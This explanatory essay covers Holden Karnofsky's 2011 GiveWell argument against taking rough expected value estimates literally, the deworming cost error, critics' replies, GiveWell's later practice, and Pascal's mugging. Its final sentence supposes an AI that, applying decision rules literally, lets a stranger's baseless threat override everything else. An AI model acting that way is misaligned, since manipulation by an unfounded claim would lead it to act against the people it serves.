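# Holden Karnofsky's "Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally" (2011) and the debate over it

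## What the essay argued

In 2011 GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors, published *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky. The essay is about how far a donor should trust a rough calculation of the good a donation will do. Karnofsky argued that the rougher the calculation, the more the donor should rely on what they already had reason to expect of donations in general. A very high figure based on guesses should therefore barely change what they expect.

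The argument uses three terms from probability. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of five lives. A prior is the set of probabilities a person assigns to an action's possible values before seeing an estimate of its value. Estimate error is the spread of possible gaps between the estimate and the true value.

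### GiveWell and the deworming dispute

GiveWell was a small organisation in 2011, when it counted $5,285,992 in donations to its recommended charities. Karnofsky (2012), in *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*, described its method from 2007 to 2011 as finding the best existing organisations and supporting them with no strings attached. In practice, GiveWell asked charities for evidence that their own work succeeded and passed over those that could not provide it.

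Giving What We Can, a group that encouraged people to give more and to give more effectively, put its weight elsewhere. It relied heavily on cost-effectiveness estimates, figures for the good done per dollar, which in health usually take the form of dollars per disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), a unit of health lost to illness or early death. A standard reference work, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), put the treatment of intestinal worms at about $3.4 per DALY, which made it one of the best buys in global health. (Spreadsheet errors had flattered that figure by a factor of about 100, as GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* later showed, but nobody in the dispute knew this yet.)

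In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) explained that it could not recommend the charity Deworm the World because it had found almost no information about the charity's spending and projects. Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, now better known as William MacAskill, objected in the comments. Deworm the World spent about 74% of its money on technical assistance and on scaling up deworming programmes. Crouch argued that even if it wasted the rest, the cost would rise from $3.4 to $4.6 per DALY, still slightly better than the most optimistic figure for tuberculosis treatment, so a donor could recommend the charity without knowing what the other 26% achieved. Karnofsky replied that the multiplication was invalid. He said that 74% of programme A can be a worse bet than 100% of programme B even when the best available estimates make A twice as good as B.

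Crouch and Karnofsky explained their views further in August 2010, under GiveWell's *Cost-effectiveness estimates*. Crouch held that uncertainty counts against a programme only if the donor is risk-averse or the errors tend to be optimistic. Karnofsky disagreed and offered a puzzle about height. Men's heights average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3, and a very unreliable measurement puts Alan at 100 inches and Bob at 20. Karnofsky asked whether half of Alan's true height is greater than the whole of Bob's. Taken at face value, the measurements give 50 inches for Alan and 20 for Bob. Yet almost every man is close to 69 inches tall, so Bob's full height is probably greater than half of Alan's, even if the measurements are as likely to be too high as too low.

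Crouch accepted that the highest estimates are probably too high and the lowest too low, but disagreed with Karnofsky about how large these errors are. Crouch thought that health interventions in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by four orders of magnitude, and charities carrying out the same intervention by only one, so choosing the right intervention matters most. Karnofsky replied that the comparison must also account for error in the estimates, which he guessed made up about half of the apparent difference between interventions.

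A year later, the essay generalised this reply. Karnofsky also aimed it at donors who thought that charities that reduce the risk of human extinction were the best to support given "any imaginable probability of success", because the survival of humanity was at stake.

### Explicit expected value

Karnofsky called the approach he opposed "explicit expected value", or EEV, which ranks options by a rough calculated estimate without regard to how reliable that estimate is. A donor who reasons this way multiplies several guesses together to get a value V per dollar. The donor concedes that V is very rough, but points out that it is as likely to be too low as too high, and concludes that V is the expected value. The donor then handles any remaining doubt about the charity by discounting V by a percentage, so even if the charity wastes three quarters of its money, a quarter of V may still be more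 than any alternative offers.

GiveWell's essay first argues that EEV conflicts with common sense. If someone could save a drowning child for certain by ruining a $1,000 suit, but made a wild guess that the same $1,000 would save two lives through medical research, then under EEV they should let the child drown. EEV also gives no reason to check a claim that already looks excellent. Karnofsky imagines people who believe they can control the weather and value trying so highly that a costly test of whether it works never seems worth the money. EEV would also give charities bad incentives. If donors pay for the highest estimate however weak its basis, a charity does best to announce that it works on a highly rated programme and disclose nothing that might lower the estimate.

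These objections vary in strength. The objection about incentives concerns how charities would respond, and it would stand even if every estimate were sound. The objection about investigation works only against the crude procedure, because a donor who considered the whole range of possible values, and tried to maximise expected value over that range, would seek more information whenever it was likely enough to change the decision. Karnofsky treated this part of the essay as a sketch of what unnerved him. The argument he thought decisive concerns the step from saying that an estimate is "as likely to be too low as too high" to treating it as the expected value.

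### Why an unbiased estimate misleads

In statistics, an estimating method is unbiased if its estimates average out to the true value. EEV requires that options with an estimate of 10 be worth 10 on average, which an unbiased method does not guarantee. If few options are worth 10 and a great many are worth about 1, most of the options estimated at 10 will be ordinary ones that happened to be overestimated. A donor who picks the option with the highest estimate is therefore selecting partly for overestimation.

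Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces an example from James Smith and Robert Winkler, who described the effect in 2006. Three options are each worth zero, and each receives an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1. If someone picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be 0.85 on average, but the option will still be worth zero. Coverage Critic (2019) notes that Karnofsky did not mention the phenomenon directly, though the essay prescribes a remedy for it.

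The essay's own example was a website that ranks beers. A new beer with three perfect reviews should not outrank one that hundreds of people have rated nearly as highly, and BeerAdvocate prevented this with a formula:

weighted rank = (v ÷ (v + m)) × R + (m ÷ (v + m)) × C

Here R is the beer's average review, v the number of its reviews, C the average across the site (3.66 at the time) and m a constant that the site had set at 10. The formula in effect adds ten imaginary reviews at the site average to each beer's real ones. A single five-star review lifts a beer from 3.66 to 3.78, ten bring it to 4.33, and a hundred to 4.88. If a restaurant guide used the same numbers, a new place with three reviews averaging 5 stars would score 3.97, while an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 would score 4.70. EEV would rank the newer place higher.

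Applying the method to charity raises two difficulties. The first is choosing m, which BeerAdvocate set at 10 without formal justification. When the site lowered it, Karnofsky recalled, little-known beers overtook the mainstream ones at the top of the list. The second is finding the average. BeerAdvocate knew its own, but for a deworming charity it is unclear whether the relevant average is that of deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all altruistic spending, and nobody has measured any of these.

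### The normal model

A cost-effectiveness estimate does not come with a number of reviews, so GiveWell's essay needed another way of setting the weights. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. The model assumes that the prior follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the estimate error does too. Call the mean of the prior μ and its standard deviation σ, and suppose that the estimate is E, with an error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives an adjusted mean of

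(μ/σ² + E/s²) ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²)

This is the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by its precision (the inverse of its variance). The adjusted variance is 1 ÷ (1/σ² + 1/s²), which is smaller than either σ² or s². BeerAdvocate's formula has the same structure. Its constant m corresponds to the variance of a single review divided by the variance of true quality among beers, so a site should set m high if reviews of the same beer vary widely or if beers differ little in quality.

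Karnofsky's charts used a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10. Zero stands for an average use of the money, and 1 for a use one standard deviation better. With these numbers the adjusted mean is 10/(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. An error of 0.5 gives an adjusted mean of 8, so a precise estimate changes little. An error of 1, as wide as the prior, gives 5, halfway between the prior mean and the estimate. An error of 3 gives 1, and an error of 10 gives about 0.1. In this last case an average result is only one standard deviation of the error below the estimate, and the estimate has almost no influence on the donor's final view.

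Karnofsky noted that the same analysis works for logarithms, which suit quantities that differ by multiples. This makes his 2010 position easier to understand. If errors account for as much of the variation between estimates as real differences do, the adjustment halves every distance on the logarithmic scale, and a programme that looks five times as good as another becomes about 2.2 times as good (the square root of five). A charity that runs the better-looking programme but wastes half its money then loses nearly all of its advantage.

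The result that drew most attention comes from making the error as large as the estimate. Let the estimate be X and let its error also have a standard deviation of X, so that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The precision of the estimate is then 1/X² and that of the prior is 1, and the adjusted mean is

(X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

This expression reaches its maximum of 0.5 at X = 1, then falls. An estimate of 10 is worth about 0.1 after adjustment, and an estimate of 1,000 about 0.001. Past a certain point, then, a higher rough estimate should lead one to expect less good. Karnofsky used this to answer Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger with no evidence threatens a harm so vast that even a tiny probability of it seems to justify giving in.

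The decline depends entirely on the assumption that the error grows in step with the estimate. If the error is instead fixed at s, the adjusted mean is X/(1 + s²), which keeps rising with X. With an error of 10, for instance, an estimate of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 9.9. Bayes's rule and a normal prior are enough to show that rough estimates need a discount. The further claim that higher estimates should count for less also requires a reason to think that a rough estimate's likely error grows with its size.

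### Independent checks

Karnofsky gave that reason in November 2011, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Rough calculations for different charities use quite different frameworks, but he suggested that the probability that the right answer was "average" all along stays constant. Setting the error equal to X keeps the chance of an average or worse result at 16%, however large X becomes. He added that a figure far beyond what seems plausible is, for that reason, more likely to contain a mistake.

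The post then asks what happens when a donor has several estimates. Suppose that K independent calculations all arrive at X, each with an error of X. Averaging them leaves the figure at X but divides the variance of the error by K, and the adjusted mean becomes

KX/(X² + K)

With K independent estimates, the adjusted value peaks at √K/2, when X = √K. Four estimates raise the highest value a donor can reasonably reach from 0.5 to 1, and a hundred raise it to 5.

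| Estimate X | One estimate, error fixed at 1 | One estimate, error X | Four independent estimates, error X each | 100 independent estimates, error X each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.10 |

When X is small compared with √K, the formula gives roughly X, so comparing estimates is useful to a donor. When X is much larger than √K, it gives roughly K/X, and another independent check is worth more than a higher estimate. Karnofsky concluded that donors should focus on quantifying their options when their information is good and on improving that information when it is poor, as he thought it plainly was in charity. This supported GiveWell's existing practice of requiring a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to pass a threshold and, among those that passed, preferring the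 charity with the more robust case, meaning one more likely to survive further checking.

The checks must be independent, and here Karnofsky was wary of his own model. Several formal calculations of the same charity's impact tend to share data and simplifying assumptions, so their errors are correlated. If that correlation is 0.25, no number of such estimates can be more informative than four independent ones. He therefore recommended looking at a charity from different angles, as an investigative journalist would, and seeking out places where its account of itself might not match the facts. The case for mosquito nets is an example. In the discussion under the August essay, he pointed out that it included several randomised trials and large national campaigns with similar results, and that deaths are easier to count than illness. By contrast, he knew of only one randomised study of deworming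 that tried to count the benefits to untreated children, and it covered 75 schools in one area of Kenya.

### How Karnofsky used the model

Karnofsky wrote in the GiveWell essay that he trusted his intuitions more than the framework, which was not meant as a procedure to follow, and that he would still reject EEV if the framework turned out to be flawed. In the November post he again called the model an illustration of his views, not a justification for them. Finding a fault in the equations therefore does not refute him, but the equations also add little support beyond what his intuitions already provided.

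Karnofsky opposed applying the formula mechanically because he saw no reasonable way to put numbers on the prior or the estimate's error. His sense of what donations achieve drew on far more experience than he could list, and a formal prior that left most of it out might be less accurate than his gut feeling. He admitted that people who trust their gut may believe what they like, and hoped that open discussion would correct for this.

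He also rejected two shortcuts. Some donors said they had no real prior, so they could take rough estimates more or less literally. Karnofsky replied that anyone who has acted and seen the results knows something about what actions usually achieve. Others multiplied their estimates by a seemingly cautious 1% or 10%. Such a discount doesn't account for how strong the prior is or how far the estimate is from it. In the model where an estimate of X has an error of X, the correct multiplier is 1/(X² + 1), so even a 99.99% discount is too small once the estimate exceeds about 100.

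The essay offers habits of judgement rather than a formula. The more money or effort a proposal required of him, the more evidence Karnofsky asked for. He tried to judge how much of the difference between two estimates was real, and gave most weight to conclusions that unrelated lines of analysis supported. If an argument based on thin evidence led to an absurd conclusion, he took that as a sign that the conclusion was far outside his prior. He was also sceptical about charity in particular from the start, because in his experience studying an estimate more closely usually revealed more unwarranted optimism.

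GiveWell still takes a similar approach. Its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, published in December 2023, describes sceptical adjustments that staff make without specifying formal priors. They cut the main finding on deworming and adult income by 87%, because nobody has replicated it and it looks implausibly large, but take the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value. Staff now adjust the separate inputs to a calculation rather than its final result, because they find it easier to judge how much deworming might plausibly affect income than how cost-effective a whole programme might plausibly be.

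### Expected value as a goal and as a method

Toby Ord, a philosopher and co-founder of Giving What We Can, replied under GiveWell's essay the day after it appeared. He accepted the adjustment, under which someone who scores 150 on one IQ test should expect a lower score on the next because the population average is 100. He wrote that Giving What We Can had long weighted its estimates informally in this way. But he objected that Karnofsky had failed to separate the policy of choosing the option with the highest expected value from the question of how to calculate that value, and that only bad calculation was at fault. Commenters on LessWrong, a rationality forum where Karnofsky had also posted the essay, made the same point. One of them said the argument would have been much easier to accept if the essay had stated this plainly at the start.

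Karnofsky accepted the distinction. He too aimed to do as much expected good as possible, and was not averse to risk in his giving. But he doubted that Ord agreed with him very much, because Giving What We Can seemed to rank charities in the order of the DCP2 estimates and had published nothing on how large the errors in those estimates might be. Ord replied that the group quoted the raw numbers because it had no other computed numbers.

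Amodei thought the objection was correct but missed the more important issue. He thought expected value was a fine goal, but that calculating it explicitly was often a poor method because the calculation is too hard to do well. He compared it to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth, which is valid in principle but hopeless in practice. The benefits of promoting the rule of law in a country, for example, come through small changes in the behaviour of millions of people, so a rough judgement that social stability is very good may be closer to the truth than any product of guessed probabilities. He argued that how a donor approximates expected value can affect the result as much as whether the donor is averse to risk.

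Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, pressed Amodei on this. He argued that the true values of charitable projects plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often misses such differences, and he could see no way of finding the best projects without explicit computation. Amodei conceded that calculations can inform a decision and raise warnings, but he thought them rarely decisive and feared that people lose sight of the caveats once they write numbers down. Karnofsky added that he had written the essay largely to answer a defence of EEV that this exchange had not addressed. According to that defence, one may treat the quantifiable part of a decision as its expected value so long as the unquantifiable part seems equally likely to favour either side. In the normal model, whatever the calculation leaves out widens the estimate error, which pulls the answer towards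 the prior even when the omissions favour neither side.

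## The dispute over priors and errors

Most of Karnofsky's critics accepted that one should adjust a rough estimate towards what one already expects. They objected to the prior he used, which made outstanding charities almost impossible, and to his assumption that a rough estimate's error grows as fast as the estimate.

How much an estimate should change a donor's expectations depends heavily on the prior. Suppose a donor believes an invention has a 49.99% chance of being worthless, a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 0.01% chance of being worth 100. Its expected value is 0.51, nearly all of it from the chance that it is worth 1. An analyst then reports that the invention is worth 100. The analyst's method gives the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, so a report of 100 is four times as likely if the invention is worth 100 than if it isn't. The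 report raises the expected value only to 0.54. If the donor's prior probabilities had instead been 49%, 50% and 1%, the same report would have raised the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4.

### The case against a normal prior

In the comments under GiveWell's November 2011 post, Carl Shulman, a researcher on risks to humanity's future, argued against assuming that charities' cost-effectiveness follows a normal distribution. Vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Yet under a normal distribution, only one charity in tens of thousands lies more than four standard deviations above the mean, and only one in hundreds of billions more than seven. A charity 100 times as good as the one at the 90th percentile would lie at least 128 standard deviations above the mean, assuming the average charity does no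 harm.

Shulman argued that no evidence could overcome such odds, because a hoax or a systematic mistake would always be more likely. Someone with this prior could not believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination or Norman Borlaug's work on the Green Revolution did far more good than ordinary spending. Such a donor would also have little use for GiveWell, since spreading money across all charities would do nearly as well.

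Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold a normal prior over lives or DALYs saved. He had used one to keep the illustration simple, and he thought a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, was quite defensible. How well this answers Shulman depends on the width of the curve. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten, about one charity in 2,000 is at least 100 times as good as the one at the 90th percentile. If it is a factor of three, about one in 45 million is. Toby Ord thought even a log-normal prior gave too little probability to very high values, given smallpox eradication and the Green Revolution, and pointed out that it gives no probability to charities that do harm. His own informal prior mixed normal, log-normal and more skewed distributions.

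Shulman also offered a reductio he called the "Charity Doomsday Argument". If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting advanced civilisation, then some past projects were immensely cost-effective, because they helped to protect an enormous number of future lives. His example was asteroid tracking, which had covered 90% of asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs, for a few million dollars a year. But a normal or log-normal prior makes immense cost-effectiveness almost impossible, so it implies that humanity is almost certainly heading for early extinction, stagnation or a cramped future. Shulman found it absurd that intuitions about charity should settle such a question without empirical investigation. Someone who held the prior consistently and then saw humanity colonise the galaxy would have to conclude that they had gone mad or that someone was faking the evidence.

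### What the prior describes

In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) answered that critics had misunderstood his prior. It described the expected value that a better-informed analysis would assign to an action, not how well the action might turn out. He drew a comparison with a naive investor's investments. Several in a hundred might make enormous gains, yet Karnofsky would give each a negative expected value. The relevant question for a donor is therefore how likely it is that they have found an unusually good opportunity that others have missed.

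This argument accounts for the Green Revolution better than for vaccination. Few people could have known in advance that Borlaug's team would succeed on such a scale, so the expected value of its work at the time may have been much less remarkable than the results. But vaccines save lives cheaply and predictably year after year, so their expected advantage over typical spending in rich countries was also large.

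The reply also weakens the doomsday argument. Karnofsky's charts compared a donation only with other donations. If the future is vast, ordinary good works may also have some small chance of affecting it, so the scale for comparing all actions becomes larger. The prior then implies only that few actions are far better than the rest, and nothing about humanity's prospects. However, a donor's experience of charities whose effects they have seen is a poor guide to how widely actions differ on this larger scale.

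Karnofsky also denied that a very low prior prevents evidence from persuading people. If someone generates a random whole number between 1 and 10^100 and reports it, a listener readily believes the report, even though that number had a tiny prior probability. This is true, but it does not answer Shulman's point about error. A faulty generator or a liar would be very unlikely to produce that particular number, so the report is strong evidence for it. Mistakes in charity evaluation, by contrast, quite often produce the conclusion that a programme is a hundred times better than average.

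### How fast the error grows

Ord also doubted that an estimate of X should have an error of X. He agreed that the error should rise with the estimate, but suggested X/2 or the square root of X instead. With Karnofsky's normal prior, an error of X/2 gives an adjusted value of X/(1 + X²/4), which peaks at 1 when X is 2 and then falls. An error of √X gives X/(1 + X), which keeps rising towards 1. In this model, then, higher estimates lead to lower adjusted values only if the error eventually grows faster than the square root of the estimate.

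Karnofsky replied to Ord that any error proportional to the estimate would preserve his conclusion, and defended proportionality with the reasons given in his post. Another commenter, Ron Noble, found the result too counterintuitive to accept, because if the error is symmetrical and grows with the estimate, then the better a charity looks, the more seriously one must take the possibility that it is terrible. Karnofsky answered that this oddity disappears in a log-normal version, and that the falling curve matched his own reactions. He said that if he had calculated that mosquito nets save a life for $0.0001, he would have immediately assumed he had made a mistake.

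The log-normal version separates the effect of the prior from that of the error. Suppose, in an example neither side used, that the natural logarithm of a donation's value has a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the error in the logarithm always has a standard deviation of 2. The adjusted logarithm is then one fifth of the estimated one, with a variance of 0.8. An estimate of 1,000 has a logarithm of 6.9, which shrinks to 1.4, so the median adjusted value is about 4.

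The mean is higher than the median because a log-normal distribution has a long upper tail. If the logarithm has mean m and variance v, the mean value is e^(m + v/2), which here is about 6. An estimate of 1,000,000 has an adjusted mean of about 24. The shrinkage is severe, but the higher estimate still ranks higher. The last column of the table instead uses Karnofsky's rule, under which the error in the logarithm is as large as the logarithm itself.

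| Estimate | Expected value, log error fixed at 2 | Expected value, log error equal to the log of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 24 | 1.8 |

With no estimate, the donor's expected value in this example is 1.6. An extravagant estimate barely changes that figure under Karnofsky's rule, but raises it about fifteenfold if the error is fixed.

Karnofsky thought the exact shape of the prior mattered less than whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If an impact ten times as large is always more than ten times as rare, each further tenfold step adds less to the expected value. If it is less than ten times as rare, each step adds more, and the expected value is infinite before the donor sees any estimate. He believed his conclusions held for any reasonable prior under which the probability falls faster, though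 he said he had not proved this.

There is good reason to think he was right when the error equals the estimate. An estimate of X is then only about 1.65 times as likely if the true value is X as if it is zero, so it can hardly make the far tail more important than the prior already made it. With a smaller or fixed error, passing the test is not enough. A log-normal prior passes it, but the table shows that higher estimates still rank above lower ones. Karnofsky's critics could therefore resist his conclusion by disputing the error, without assuming an extremely fat-tailed prior.

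### Counting the prior twice

The adjustment also assumes that the estimate is a raw measurement. If the analyst has already allowed for how rarely charities excel, the estimate includes a prior, and a donor who shrinks it again applies the same scepticism twice. In the normal model, a raw measurement of 10 with an error of 1 should become 5. If the analyst reports 5 and the donor takes it for a raw measurement, the donor shrinks it to 2.5. The mistake can be hard to spot, because the analyst may have allowed for only some reasons for doubt, or may simply have dropped arguments whose results looked too good to be true.

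GiveWell faced this problem when Noah Haber, a winner of its contest for critiques of its work, proposed ranking programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. In its 2023 reply, GiveWell argued that this would over-correct, because its staff had already adjusted most of the inputs. For example, they keep only 74% of the measured effect of vitamin A supplements on deaths. A second discount would penalise programmes with weak evidence, such as deworming, more than staff thought was warranted.

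### Combining several models

In the 2014 paper, Karnofsky tried to express his view without relying on a single prior. He compared two bets, each with an expected payoff of $50. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known company goes public, and the bettor's cautious best guess is that this has a 50% chance of happening. The bets are equal under ordinary expected value reasoning, but Karnofsky thought the second calculation should carry less weight.

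His framework treats every way of judging an action as a model, including expert opinion, the record of similar actions and the prior itself. Model i gives an expected value eᵢ. The uncertainty uᵢ is the standard deviation of the answers that the model might give if someone corrected its flaws and added what it leaves out. If these possible answers follow independent normal distributions, a standard way of combining the models gives

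(e₁/u₁² + e₂/u₂² + …) ÷ (1/u₁² + 1/u₂² + …)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the bettor's poor record with past bets suggests a loss of $10, with an uncertainty of $20. If the coin calculation has an uncertainty of $5, the combined value is about $46. If the company calculation has an uncertainty of $100, the combined value is a loss of about $8. The bettor should take the first bet and refuse the second, although both calculations gave $50.

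The formula extends the weighting in the 2011 essay to any number of viewpoints, so the same dispute over how to set the weights applies. To answer complaints about the normal distribution, Karnofsky worked through an example with very fat tails, but he used medians because the tails made the means unrealistically high. He acknowledged this technical weakness but maintained that the qualitative points applied to means as well. However, expected value is a mean, and his critics' case rests on rare, enormous successes, which barely change a median. The example therefore does not show that the adjustment would still work with a fat-tailed prior for someone maximising expected value.

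### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

Karnofsky published a less formal companion piece at the same time, GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). Sequence thinking means making a best guess on each question in a chain and accepting whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking means looking at a decision from several perspectives and giving less weight to the less robust ones, however extreme their conclusions. In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

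Karnofsky's example compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one whose research might improve the odds of space colonisation. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for the vaccination charity twice, and discounts the estimate for the research charity by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, which together divide it by 8,000. The research charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, as it easily can be if it counts the inhabitants of other planets. A cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one uncertain point in favour of research, and weighs it against the vaccination charity's track record, support among experts and apparent competence.

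One of Karnofsky's arguments for cluster thinking is that a long chain of reasoning fails if a single step is wrong. The economist Robin Hanson defended paying for cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, with ten propositions to which he gave probabilities of 50% to 80% each. If one of them deserved a probability of one in 100,000, or if Hanson had overlooked a condition that unlikely, the resulting estimate would be useless. Karnofsky also argued that successful forecasting systems combine several models, and that a model that disagreed with the rest by a factor of ten billion would be treated as a probable coding error.

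Karnofsky conceded that cluster thinking can look strange, because it may give the same weight to the judgement that one charity is better run as to the claim that another's goal is 200 billion times as important. It is also harder to explain and to argue with. He thought sequence thinking was better for discussion and for finding new ideas, and saw both styles as approximations to an ideal that people cannot follow in practice. The two styles agree when a calculation is robust enough. When it is not, cluster thinking limits the weight of each perspective, which has much the same effect as a sceptical prior, and a critic can fairly ask why a large and uncertain number should count no more than a small one.

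### The deworming error

GiveWell found five errors in the DCP2 deworming figure in 2011, after obtaining the spreadsheet behind it. Correcting them raised the estimated cost from $3.41 to $326.43 per DALY. Including long-term effects, which the original calculation had left out, lowered it to $138.28. GiveWell's best estimate for deworming was $30 to $80, or roughly 9 to 23 times the published cost. The charity overheads that Crouch and Karnofsky had argued about in 2010 would have raised the published cost by about a third.

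Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom, lasting cognitive impairment due to roundworm. The calculation used a prevalence of 22% among Latin American children aged 5 to 14, when the correct figure was about 0.23%. This overestimate arose partly because every child at risk was counted as a sufferer. The calculation also gave the symptom a severity of 0.463, nearly as bad as blindness, instead of 0.024, because two entries in a reference table had been swapped. A simple cross-check would have exposed the problem, since the figures implied that this symptom caused 11.2 million DALYs a year in these children, while the official total for all roundworm symptoms in the group was 31,000.

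GiveWell grew more suspicious when Jonah Sinick, the volunteer who had defended explicit computation against Amodei, built an independent estimate from the chapter's references and got a much higher cost. By 2013 Sinick had changed his mind and favoured relying on many weak arguments over one relatively strong one. Karnofsky later listed this position among the forerunners of cluster thinking.

The episode supports Karnofsky on the size of errors. A respected publication had published an estimate that was off by a factor of about 100, while Crouch believed that health interventions differed by a factor of about 10,000. But GiveWell had picked this estimate partly because it looked odd, so this one error cannot show how large errors typically are. Real differences were also substantial. In a follow-up, GiveWell's corrected figure still ranged from $77 per DALY in East Asia and the Pacific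 to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa.

### Where a prior can come from

The deworming figure, the second best in DCP2's ranking, is also consistent with the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic objected in 2019 that Bayesian remedies for the curse require well-founded priors and a good idea of how large the errors are, and that donors have neither. This objection is stronger in some fields than in others.

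GiveWell's work on mosquito nets is an easier case. Its model reduced the estimated effect of nets by 59% in Chad to account for insecticide resistance, but by only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria, based on very noisy tests. Staff decided they should adjust such figures towards a regional average, which they could estimate from other countries' tests. A donor comparing vaccination with research on space colonisation has no such set of similar cases from which to estimate an average. Even in global health, GiveWell admits that it rarely observes true values, so it cannot show that its sceptical adjustments bring its estimates closer to them.

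Its recent reviews of past grants provide a partial check. In June 2026, GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) described four of them:

| Programme | What the review found |
|---|---|
| New Incentives, which pays Nigerian carers small sums when children are vaccinated | About 8,000 deaths averted where GiveWell had expected 4,000, mainly because the cost per child was half the forecast |
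| Chlorine dispensers for drinking water | About a third as many users as expected |
| Mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo | About as cost-effective as expected, or slightly more |
| Support for pneumonia treatment in Tanzania | About as cost-effective as expected |

Alex Cohen, who leads the team behind the first reviews, called the original estimates "pretty noisy". They were off by factors of two and three, in both directions, which is much less than the deworming error. But the four examples were chosen for a webinar and are not a representative sample. The New Incentives review also combined the programme's enrolment and cost data with existing evidence on vaccines, rather than measuring deaths directly.

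The New Incentives case also shows how a sceptical adjustment could deprive people of a good programme. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* applied a normal-prior adjustment to GiveWell's estimates and concluded that a low prior could justify giving the programme less money. GiveWell had also hesitated, because its first estimates were close to the minimum it required, and Cohen now thinks that turning the programme down would have been a mistake. A prior should sometimes lead a donor to underrate a good programme, so one success does not discredit it.

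### GiveWell's present practice

Cost-effectiveness now counts for more at GiveWell than a reader of the 2011 essay might expect. On a page updated in September 2026, GiveWell (2026) describes its cost-effectiveness analyses as the single most important input into its grant recommendations. It also calls the numbers extremely rough and warns readers not to take them literally. As in 2011, GiveWell uses them mainly to decide whether a programme passes a threshold, and relies heavily on other factors, such as an organisation's track record, when estimates are close.

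Since May 2026 the threshold has been six times the value of a benchmark, which represents giving cash to people in poverty and counts only their increased consumption. GiveWell used to base the benchmark on the charity GiveDirectly's cash programme. New research then led GiveWell to conclude that it had underestimated even this programme's cost-effectiveness by a factor of three to four. It changed the basis of the benchmark but kept its value about the same, so that older estimates would remain comparable.

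GiveWell also shows more of its uncertainty than it once did. In 2023 it planned to give 25th and 75th percentiles for important inputs and, in some models, for the final result. In an illustration for a mosquito net campaign in Uganda, the best guess was 18 times the value of cash transfers, with percentiles of 7 and 27. GiveWell still ranks programmes by the best guess, but its staff also ask whether they trust a programme's managers and whether experts support it. They do not always convert the answers into the model's units, and GiveWell defends this practice with Karnofsky's arguments for cluster thinking.

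Much of the current effort goes into finding mistakes that a range of percentiles would not reveal. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, staff have written versions of the models for all its top charities in only 15 to 25 lines, and now regularly check that the models are consistent with one another. GiveWell (2026) plans to seek outside perspectives this year on its estimates for nets and seasonal malaria medicine, because most of its important modelling insights have come from new perspectives, not from refining particular numbers.

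## Whether the adjustment answers Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky presented his adjustment as an answer to Pascal's mugging, and it does give a donor a reason to ignore a stranger's baseless promise. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality who founded LessWrong, invented the thought experiment to raise a harder problem. He meant to show that a standard rule for forming beliefs and a standard rule for making decisions break down when used together.

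### The problem Yudkowsky posed

In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky started from a complexity penalty, a rule that gives a hypothesis a lower prior the more information it takes to specify. In the usual form, each extra bit halves the prior, so a 20-bit hypothesis has a prior of about one in a million.

However, enormous numbers can take very little information to specify. In the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation, 3↑↑3 means 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes that many layers high. A short program can compute either. Yudkowsky's mugger demands five dollars and threatens to use powers from outside our universe to kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people, an even larger number. His story is complicated and therefore improbable, but its probability is still far greater than 1 in 3↑↑↑↑3.

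The problem arises even without a mugger, because any action has some tiny chance of affecting that many people under some strange hypothesis. An action's expected value is a sum over all the hypotheses, and if the values grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the sum doesn't converge. Yudkowsky worried that an AI following these rules literally might let the mugger's claim override everything else, where a person would dismiss it.

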